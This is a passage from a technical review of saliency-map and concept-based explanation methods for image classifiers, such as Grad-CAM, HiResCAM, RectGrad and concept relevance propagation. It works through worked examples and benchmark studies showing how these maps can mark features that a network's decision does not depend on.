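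The overlap is therefore probably larger than their results suggest, but their general point still holds. Like Morcos and colleagues, they studied selectivity only for classes, so the comparison has yet to be made for concepts such as "airplane" in a scene network.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied unlabelled concepts in two multilingual language models, mainly M-BERT. The concepts were 13 grammatical properties, such as tense and number, across nine languages. For each property, they ranked the 768 units of a layer in three ways. Two used probes, and the third compared each unit's average activation between, for example, singular and plural words.

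They then changed the values of the top-ranked units and measured how the models' predictions shifted with respect to that property. The units chosen by comparing averages were not especially useful to a probe, but the models used them more than the units chosen by either probe-based ranking. Researchers choosing units to ablate may therefore do better to start from averages than from a probe's weights.

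## How can such units mislead a saliency map?

Ablating each of a layer's 512 units on one picture takes 512 runs of the network. Many saliency maps need only one forward and one backward pass, but they estimate the effect of a change without making it. A unit that responds to something in the picture can therefore appear on the map even if the network's answer doesn't depend on that unit.

### Three common maps

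The methods start from the network's score *y* for one class, such as "runway", before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The *input gradient* of a pixel *x*ᵢ is

∂*y* / ∂*x*ᵢ

which is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Software calculates it backwards, from the score to the pixels. If *R* is the gradient that arrives at a unit from the layer above, and *a* is the unit's activation, then a unit that applies max(0, *x*) passes on:

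- *input gradient*: *R* if *a* > 0, otherwise 0
- *guided backpropagation*: *R* if *a* > 0 and *R* > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation therefore blocks negative gradients at every such unit. This makes the maps sharper, but *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat for which the "boxer" and "tiger cat" maps look almost the same.

Their own method, Grad-CAM, goes back only as far as a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It gives each unit *k* a weight, which is the average gradient over the *Z* positions of the unit's activation map *A*ₖ. It then adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative values to zero:

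αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

map = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

A Grad-CAM map is coarse (14 by 14 positions in VGG, a widely used image classifier), so software enlarges it and lays it over the picture. The map combines the same activation maps that network dissection labels. If the airplane unit gets a positive weight, its activation map adds to the total.

All three methods explain a score rather than the network's answer. In the invented runway-and-harbour network, a map for "runway" will mark the airplane because unit P raises the "runway" score, even though P raises the "harbour" score just as much and so never changes the answer. Using the difference between the two scores would avoid this, as it would with TCAV.

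In a real example, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, which the researchers count as robustness. This is useful if the aim is to find the dog, but someone who saw only the "boxer" map wouldn't know that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

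### Averaging over positions

Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that because Grad-CAM averages gradients, it can mark places that contributed nothing even to the score.

Suppose a "dog" unit has a map with four positions and feeds directly into the score, with position weights (4, 0, 0, 0), so only a dog at position one raises the score. In one picture the dog is at position four, and the unit's activations are (0, 0, 0, 3). The unit adds 4·0 + 0·0 + 0·0 + 0·3 = 0 to the score. But its average gradient is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the activation map by 1 and marks position four with a 3.

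Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

map = Σ (∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ) ⊙ *A*ₖ

where ⊙ means position by position. For the dog at position four, this gives 0 everywhere. The table compares this case with two others.

| Activations | Gradients | Added to the score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
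| (3, 0, 0, 0) | (4, −4, 0, 0) | 12 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (12, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |

Gradients of 4 and −4 average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map omits a dog that adds 12 to the score. Averaging can therefore remove real evidence from the map as well as add false evidence.

With gradients of (1, 1, 1, 1), Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Gradients are equal like this when the network averages each activation map and then multiplies the average by a weight *w*. Every position then has the gradient *w*/*Z*, where *Z* is the number of positions (here both are 4), so averaging the gradients changes nothing. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end this way, so the choice between the two methods doesn't matter for their last convolutional layer.

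The values on a HiResCAM map provably add up to the score minus a constant, but only if the last convolutional layer feeds into a single fully connected layer. The score is then a weighted sum of activations plus that constant, and the gradients are the weights. VGG and AlexNet have several fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them. In such networks, later layers could turn a unit's activation *a* into a score of 1 − max(0, 1 − *a*), which rises to 1 and then stays flat. At *a* = 3 the gradient is 0 and HiResCAM marks nothing, yet ablating the unit would lower the score from 1 to 0.

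The proof also applies to positions in the last convolutional layer, not to pixels. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit in a deep layer can depend on a region about 72 pixels wide. A bright spot on an enlarged map shows where the activation was, but the pixels that caused it may be some distance away.

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the final averaging. They measured how far each map was from the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's was 0 for every category, but this follows from the proof, so it doesn't test the method.

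People may well prefer the less accurate map. Workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Its maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (for the ResNet, an average IoU of 31.8%, compared with 29.1%). Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should grade explanations by this overlap. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map marks the tracks and so gets a low IoU.

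The difference could matter a lot in medicine. For a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that the network had used the heart and the body wall to find two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) also attributes Grad-CAM's misplaced highlights to the averaging.

### Irrelevant features that the network passes on

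Input gradients usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Some researchers think the scattered pixels do matter to the network's output. Others attribute the noise to abrupt jumps in the gradient, or to scores that have gone flat, as in the example above.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose that saliency maps are noisy because the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features. A unit that responds to something in the background has a positive activation, so the gradient passes through it. If every layer has at least one such unit, the gradient can reach the background pixels, and they show up on the map. If they are right, units for unintended concepts would be a natural source of noise, since they respond to things that the task may not require.

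Kim and colleagues supported this hypothesis with two experiments. In the first, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures after replacing the upper left corner of each with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The network was about as accurate as before, but its input gradients were not zero on the patch. In the second, they took 100 ordinary pictures with outlined objects and switched off activations inside the network at either background or object positions. Switching off object positions lowered the score for the correct class much more. In the activation maps, however, the network seemed to keep background features about as readily as object features. This last observation is central to the hypothesis, but they didn't measure it.

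A simpler reading of the patch experiment is that the gradient may be correct. In the version used to measure how much each map marked the patch, all the training pictures had the same patch. Nothing in training would have made the network insensitive to changes in the patch, so altering it might really change the score. The mistake would be to treat sensitivity to a change that never happened in training as a sign of what the network relies on.

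Their remedy is *Rectified Gradient*, or RectGrad. A unit passes its gradient on only if its activation times that gradient exceeds a threshold τ:

pass on *R* if *a* · *R* > τ, otherwise 0

At the pixels, the method multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel's value and drops negative results. An example from their appendix shows why they use the product. Let the score be *a*₁ + 10*a*₂ − 100*a*₃ + 1000*a*₄:

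| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Unit 1 is the most active and unit 4 has the largest gradient, but unit 2 contributes most to the score.

With τ = 0, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Other researchers had shown that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the picture, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues instead set τ separately for each layer, usually so that only the top 2% of products pass.

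The choice of threshold affects what the map appears to show. When RectGrad let through between 10% and 20% of products for a photograph of a butterfly, the map marked the butterfly along with flowers or grass, but at less than 5% it marked mainly the spots on the butterfly's wings. Someone who wants to know whether the network uses the flowers would therefore reach a different conclusion at each setting. Small contributions can also be relevant. If the evidence for a class is spread over 200 weak units, RectGrad may discard most of it.

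To test the maps, Kim and colleagues set the pixels that each method rated least important to a constant value, retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy it lost. On their summary measure, where lower is better, RectGrad scored 0.34, the input gradient 0.45 and a random ranking 0.44. When they replaced the most important pixels instead, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.54 for RectGrad and 0.56 for the other two. The input gradient was no better than the random ranking in either test. But a retrained network can learn to use other pixels, so these tests can show where the information is without showing which pixels the original network used.

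### Suppressors

A map can also mark something that the network does use, and still mislead. Suppose a network has to work out a signal *s* that is either 1 or −1. It receives two features, *x*₁ = *s* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*, where *n* is noise that is also 1 or −1, independently of the signal. The best solution is to calculate *x*₁ − *x*₂, which removes the noise:

| Signal *s* | Noise *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
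|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

On its own, *x*₂ carries no information about the signal, so a guess based on it is right half the time. The best guess from *x*₁ alone is right 75% of the time, and the best guess from both features is always right. A feature like *x*₂ is called a *suppressor*. The brightness unit in the earlier probe example was a suppressor because the probe subtracted it to recover the airplane signal.

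The gradients of *x*₁ − *x*₂ are 1 and −1, so a map of their sizes marks both features equally. Multiplying gradients by inputs can even attribute the whole score to *x*₂, which carries no information about the answer. For example, when *s* is 1 and *n* is −1, *x*₁ contributes 0 and *x*₂ contributes 1.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, stress that the best possible model *must* use suppressors when they are available. Their example is a translucent watermark that appears equally often on pictures of every class. By itself, the watermark doesn't help a network tell cats from dogs, but if it lies across the animal, the network may need to detect and subtract it. Thorat and colleagues' networks probably used an object's position in a similar way.

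A saliency map that marks a suppressor is therefore open to a different complaint from one that marks the airplane in the runway-and-harbour network:

| What the map marks | Related to the correct answer? | Does the answer depend on it? | What is wrong with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bed in a bedroom | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The airplane (unit P) | Perhaps | No | It suggests that the network used the airplane |
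| The suppressor *x*₂ | No | Yes | It suggests that *x*₂ is evidence for the answer |

Ablation can reveal that the network doesn't use P, but it would confirm that the network uses *x*₂, because setting *x*₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. Researchers need to look at the data to recognise a suppressor. In the example, *x*₁ averages 1 when the signal is 1 and −1 when the signal is −1, whereas *x*₂ averages 0 in both cases.

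Clark and colleagues cite earlier work that makes this check a rule, so that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The rule suits a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are signs of disease. It suits an engineer less well, because a network that uses a watermark to clean up its input may fail when the watermark changes. If researchers apply the rule to one feature at a time, it can also reject features that matter only together. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. Neither switch alone is associated with the answer, but together they determine it.

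### Several units behind one bright region

Even a map that marks the right pixels doesn't show what the network recognised there. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. They concluded that it had learned a gender stereotype. The map alone couldn't establish that, since a face also shows age, expression and perhaps a surgical mask. The conclusion was convincing because the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and because 78% of the doctors in its training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

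Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, address this problem by drawing a separate map for each unit. Their method builds on *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, its input *i* receives

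*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the input's activation, *w*ᵢⱼ its weight, and *z*ⱼ the sum of *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ over all the inputs of *j*. Each input thus receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

*Concept relevance propagation* (CRP) adds a step at a chosen layer, setting the relevance of every unit except the one of interest to zero, and then continues as before. The pixels that receive relevance are those that contributed to the output through that unit.

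Suppose a picture has two regions, an airliner and a stretch of pale concrete, each with an input value of 1. An "airplane" unit calculates 2 × airliner, and a "pale surface" unit calculates airliner + concrete, so both have an activation of 2. The score is twice the airplane unit's activation plus the pale surface unit's activation, which is 6.

| Region | Ordinary map | Map for the "airplane" unit | Map for the "pale surface" unit |
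|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Concrete | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The ordinary map shows a bright airliner. The separate maps show that a fifth of that brightness has to do with its being pale.

CRP can also show that an active unit isn't relevant to a particular score. Achtibat and colleagues looked at four units in a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two units for round buttons had positive relevance for the class "remote control", and a unit for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. Unit 446 was also active on the buttons but received no relevance, though it matters for the class "typewriter keyboard". Someone who had only its activation map and label might have concluded that unit 446 helped the network recognise the remote control.

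Another unit, 361, responds to thin white strokes. It helps the network recognise safes, whistles and can openers from watermarks on the pictures, but also pumas from their whiskers and spiders' webs from their threads. It is a shortcut for some classes and a sensible feature for others, so removing it altogether could do harm. On one picture of a safe, the researchers switched off the 20 units most relevant to the watermark, one after another. They judged that these units had helped the network recognise the safe, but that it could do so without them.

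CRP finds where a unit matters and how much, but people still have to name the unit. Achtibat and colleagues show them the pictures in which the unit was most *relevant* to a class, not most active. This is why unit 361 looked like a detector of written characters for one class and of whiskers for another. The researchers base the names on what they call their "subjective understanding" of these pictures, and they assume for simplicity that each unit stands for one concept. If a unit responds to both horses and dogs and someone has named it "horse", CRP may correctly mark a dog but present it as evidence of a horse. Every labelling error described earlier can carry over into CRP's explanations in this way.

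CRP doesn't remove the other problems either. When explaining the "runway" score, it would still assign relevance to unit P, and to a suppressor for cancelling noise.

In practice, though, the extra detail seems to help. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around pictures and another not to, then asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. Each explanation method had 25 participants.

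| Explanation | Noticed the border's influence | Recognised that it had none |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who used integrated gradients, another pixel-level method, did barely better than guessing, yet they were the most confident. Participants rated CRP the least clear. They also knew in advance to look for a border, which is much easier than discovering an unknown shortcut.

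### Can the concepts reproduce the output?

An explanation that lists concepts and their importance may be easy to understand but misstate what the network calculated. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that this is common and that earlier tests hid it. They studied methods that automatically find a few directions for each class in a network's last layer before the output and rate each direction's importance.

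Their standard is that someone should be able to calculate the network's output from the explanation alone. Some earlier tests used the concepts to reconstruct the layer's activations, then applied the network's own final calculation to them, ignoring the stated importances. Other tests deleted concepts, which has the same weaknesses as ablation.

Kumar and Ahuja's measure, called SURF, allows only a weighted sum. If *p*ₖ is how strongly concept *k* is present in a picture and αₖ is its importance for a class, the explanation's score for that class is

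*ŷ* = Σ αₖ*p*ₖ

They turn these scores into probabilities and compare them with the network's. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives "runway" 95% and "harbour" 5%, and the explanation gives 65% and 35%, the error is (0.30 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30.

They checked the measures on three explanations of known quality. The first was perfect because it used the network's own weights. The second replaced the importances with random numbers, and the third replaced the directions as well. SURF's error rose from 0 for the first to 0.862 for the second and 0.883 for the third. An earlier measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score. Another rated the completely random explanation better than the perfect one by some criteria.

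They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | SURF error | How often it names the network's top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Three of the seven have errors about as large as those of a random explanation, or larger. Getting the class right is also easy, since the explanation with random importances did so 97.5% of the time.

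Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. If all of an explanation's scores are too small, the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability, and the error is large even when the right class comes first. This may have happened to CRAFT. Rescaling its scores might fix that, but it wouldn't change the order of the classes, and even the sparse autoencoder's order had a correlation of only 0.37 with the network's. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts.

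Kumar and Ahuja didn't test CRP or labelled single units, and SURF applies only to the last layer. But their question applies to CRP too. The relevances of all the units in a layer add up to the score, but a person sees only a handful of those units. Achtibat and colleagues show five units for one photograph of a woodpecker. They could also report what share of the score those five account for. A low share would be a sign that the explanation omits much of what the network calculated.

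## Do saliency maps mark concepts that the decision does not depend on?

Researchers can tell whether a mark on a saliency map is false only if they know what the network's answer depends on. They seldom know this for ordinary photographs, so they test the maps on pictures and networks they have built for the purpose.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) ran the test closest to the airplane unit's situation. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them at random places into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one network to name the scenes and another to name the objects in the same pictures.

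| Test pictures | Accuracy of the scene network | Accuracy of the object network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Scene without the object | 95.5% | 9.7% |
| Object on a grey background | 9.8% | 93.1% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The scene network does slightly better without the object, probably because the object hides part of the scene. A saliency map for this network should therefore give a dog less importance than the part of the scene behind it.

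Both networks started from one trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many breeds of dog. Units often stay selective for the same concepts through retraining, so the scene network may well have had dog units that it didn't need, but Yang and Kim didn't look for them.

They compared maps in three ways:

- *Two networks, one picture*: the dog should get more importance in the map for a network that needs it than in the map for one that doesn't.
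- *Two pictures, one network*: in maps for the scene network, the dog should get less importance than the same area gets when the dog is absent.
- *A dog with no effect*: software adjusts a dog-like patch until adding it leaves all the network's scores almost unchanged. The importance of that area should then stay about the same too.

For the first comparison, they also trained ten scene networks, with dogs appearing in one kind of scene for the first network, two kinds for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the scene perfectly if dogs appear only in bamboo forests, but doesn't help if they appear in all ten kinds. When up to six kinds of scene had dogs, removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points. When seven or more did, it changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

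TCAV's scores followed these drops most closely, and Grad-CAM's maps followed them almost as closely. The other maps changed much less. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog in every case, whether or not the network's decision depended on it.

Grad-CAM and plain input gradients made the fewest mistakes in the second comparison. In the third, most of the other methods changed the importance they assigned to the patch's area by more than 10% on more than 80 of the 100 pictures. These methods included *integrated gradients*, which adds up each pixel's gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies the total by the change in that pixel.

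The third comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts both a rise and a fall in importance as mistakes, and because a patch with no overall effect can have parts that matter. For example, if the dog's head raises the "bedroom" score by 3 and its body lowers it by 3, the score stays the same, but a map that marks both parts is correct.

There is also reason to expect Grad-CAM to do well here, because the networks were ResNet-50s, in which averaging the gradients of the last convolutional layer does no harm. It might do worse on a network like VGG.

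### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw saliency maps for a network that distinguished horses from cars. The maps marked a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. This became a prominent example of a saliency map exposing a shortcut. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have marked the watermark even if the network's decision had not depended on it.

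Clark and colleagues used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a pale, translucent logo to some of them as a watermark. In the *informative* training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so guessing the class from the watermark alone would be right 80% of the time. In the *uninformative* set, half of the pictures in each class had it. The third set had no watermarks. They split the pictures into training and test sets in five ways, and for each split trained five small convolutional networks on each kind of set.

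The table gives the average AUC of each kind of network for telling dogs from cats.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row did much worse once the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs, so they were clearly using it. The networks in the second row did about equally well whatever happened to the watermark.

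Clark and colleagues then drew maps for every test picture, with and without the watermark, using five methods: integrated gradients, the related gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all the picture's pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the map gives the watermark's area the same average importance as the whole picture.

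For all five methods and all three kinds of training, the results centred on 1 for pictures without the watermark and on 2 for pictures with it. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so a value of 2 means that it receives about a quarter of the map's total importance.

| Method | Variation explained by the watermark's presence in the test picture | Variation explained by training (all three kinds) | Variation explained by training (informative or uninformative only) |
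|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 15% | 3% |

The last column is the important one. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as evidence made almost no difference to how brightly the map marked it. (The 2–3% is a share of all the variation, including the large gap between pictures with and without a watermark. Among watermarked pictures alone, training could explain more.)

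The watermark always appeared in the same corner, so a network trained on informative watermarks could also treat an empty corner as evidence for a cat. A map that reflected this would mark that corner even when the watermark was missing. None of the methods did so to any great extent.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect *salience*, their term for visual properties of the test picture such as brightness and sharp edges. They compared the maps with two measures that don't involve a network, a simple edge-detection filter and the picture's brightness, and both gave similar results to the maps.

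But some of the marks may be correct. The saliency maps marked the watermark most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, so it did affect their outputs. Networks trained on uninformative watermarks could have used the watermark as a suppressor, to remove its effect on the part of the picture beneath it. Clark and colleagues argue against this because suppression alone would lead to stronger marks for those networks than for the ones trained without watermarks, and they found the opposite. That doesn't rule out suppression, since a network may react strongly to a watermark because it wasn't in the training data.

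### The same picture with the colours recoded

A further experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to explain away. Computers usually store a white pixel as 1 and a black one as 0. They reversed this code and trained new networks. The pictures contained exactly the same information, and the networks did about as well as before. But gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. So did integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks.

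This happens because these methods multiply a pixel's effect on the score by its value, or do something close to it. Suppose a network's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness in one pixel, and the watermark raises that pixel's brightness from 0.4 to 0.9.

| Pixel | Value if white is 1 | Importance | Value if white is 0 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the watermark | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
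| With the watermark | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The network is equally sensitive to the pixel under both codes, but the watermark more than doubles the pixel's importance under one code and removes most of that importance under the other.

Both maps can be right, because integrated gradients always compares the picture with a reference. With a reference of zero, the first map compares the picture with a black one and the second compares it with a white one, and a pale logo differs more from black than from white. But a reader who doesn't know the reference can't be sure what a bright region on the map means.

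Clark and colleagues found the same dependence in a second study, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. They stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, and darkened or brightened some of them. In the informative version, the dark pictures were animals and the bright ones vehicles. Networks trained on this version used lightness, since their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer tied to the class. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, however the networks had been trained.

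Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures if the network had learned to use lightness, and no noticeable extra importance otherwise, which is roughly what a good map should do. It probably avoided the problem here because it doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, but it marked watermarks as indiscriminately as the other methods did.

### What the watermark study leaves open

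The study's largest gap is that it discards the sign of each pixel's importance. Suppose four watermark pixels each add 1 to the "dog" score in a network that uses the watermark, while in another network two of them add 1 and two subtract 1. The watermark's total contribution is 4 in the first network and 0 in the second, but the average absolute contribution per pixel is 1 in both. A signed map for "dog" could distinguish the networks, but a map of absolute values can't. Many published maps leave out the sign, so the study's criticism applies to them, but the experiment doesn't show that signed maps for a specific class would also fail.

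Clark and colleagues also didn't test Grad-CAM or plain input gradients, which did best at avoiding false marks on pasted dogs. They used one small type of network, with three rounds of convolution, and didn't examine any single units. They left the methods at their default settings, arguing that tuning a method to find the right region requires knowing that region, which people who use the maps normally don't. They didn't measure how much importance the maps gave the cats and dogs, so the animals may have been brighter than the watermark in some maps.

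### Patches and empty blocks

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which every training picture had a patch of random pixels in the corner. The saliency maps marked this patch even though, unlike the watermark, it had no meaning. The researchers caution that this doesn't imply that all the noise on saliency maps corresponds to irrelevant features.

They also compared methods by adding up the importance each one assigned to the patch. The totals were lowest for RectGrad, which is their own method, and DeepLIFT, which traces how activations differ from those for a reference picture. Maps from the other methods assigned the patch noticeable importance, even after the researchers removed the faint parts to make these maps about as sparse as RectGrad's. But the patch never changed during training, so the network's score may really have been sensitive to it.

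Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve irrelevant features. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other, in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same square with lines through it.

Shah and colleagues tested networks on images that each contained a digit block and a square block. The networks identified the digit with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square changed almost none of their answers, but their input gradients still marked both blocks. In a version of the images where the digit was always on top, the gradients marked only the digit.

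They call this *feature leakage*, because the map for one picture marks places where the evidence lies in *other* pictures. In a simplified version, each input is a row of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the correct answer, and the other nine are 0. A network can solve this by adding up the first five numbers:

| | Positions 1 to 5 | Positions 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
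| Gradient of the score | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The gradient marks five positions, although the evidence is only in the third. The gradient is correct, since a 1 at any of the five would change the score. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised network with one hidden layer can have gradients like these even though it is flexible enough to single out the right position. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

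Multiplying by the input gives the right answer in this example because the empty positions are exactly 0. It would help less with BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block contains bright lines. Multiplying by the input also made maps depend on the colour code.

On ordinary photographs, where nobody knows which pixels matter, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of their gradients. They trained new networks on pictures that kept only the highest-ranked pixels, and others on pictures that kept only the lowest-ranked. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet were more accurate with the *lowest*-ranked pixels whenever the pictures kept less than 40% of their pixels.

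Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had already found in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that many popular methods rank features no better than chance. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, beat a random ranking. All these tests require retraining, so they have the same weakness as RectGrad's pixel-removal tests.

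### What people conclude from the maps

A misleading mark on a saliency map does less harm if people can still tell what the network depends on. TCAV's developers tested whether people can, using their networks trained to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word written at the bottom. Each of 50 people saw maps for one network, made by integrated gradients and by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. They then rated how important the word and the rest of the picture were to that network.

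People identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of saliency map led people to the correct conclusion, the other kind didn't.

The researchers judged whether the word or the picture was more important by testing the networks on pictures without words. This test is imperfect, because a network that can recognise a cab from either the word or the picture will do well without the word, even if it uses the word when it is there. The result is more convincing for the network trained with random words, because using those words would not have helped it in training. People who saw that network's maps for cabs noticed no difference in importance between the word and the picture.

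### Maps of networks with random weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2018, and Yang and Kim report that some methods produced maps that looked identical before and after. Shah and colleagues list guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input among the methods that fail such tests, while plain input gradients pass.

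A map that hardly changes when the weights are randomised may still be accurate for both networks. Random weights still pass on edges and bright areas, so the random network's scores depend on them. If the method also multiplies by the input, a bright object on a black background will stand out whatever the weights are. The test is better evidence about what people can infer from a map than about whether the map is accurate. If a bird's outline appears on the map of a network that has learned nothing, its appearance on a trained network's map can't be evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

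Passing the test isn't strong evidence of accuracy either. Plain input gradients pass, but they marked the irrelevant block in BlockMNIST. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

### Concept units, or edges and contrast?

The false marks described here don't require units for unintended concepts. Some of them fall on patches of random pixels, which aren't a concept. Networks trained without watermarks had no training pressure to develop a watermark unit, yet their maps marked the watermark most strongly. An edge filter, which has no units, picks out much the same areas. In BlockMNIST, the marks on the empty block may come from units for the *intended* concept. A convolutional unit that detects part of a digit works at every position, so a line in the empty block can partly activate it and let the gradient through.

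It could still be true that concept units make such marks brighter. The pasted dogs are the most likely case, because the scene network may have kept dog units from ImageNet. But dogs also have edges and contrast, and Yang and Kim's comparisons can't separate these from the concept. An experiment on their scene network could do so:

1. Find the dog units with a separate set of photographs.
2. Keep only those whose removal leaves the network's probabilities unchanged on the test pictures.
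3. Draw the maps with and without these units, and measure how much importance falls on the dog.
4. Do the same with equally active units that have other labels.
5. Replace the dogs with meaningless shapes of the same brightness, contrast and sharpness, and repeat.

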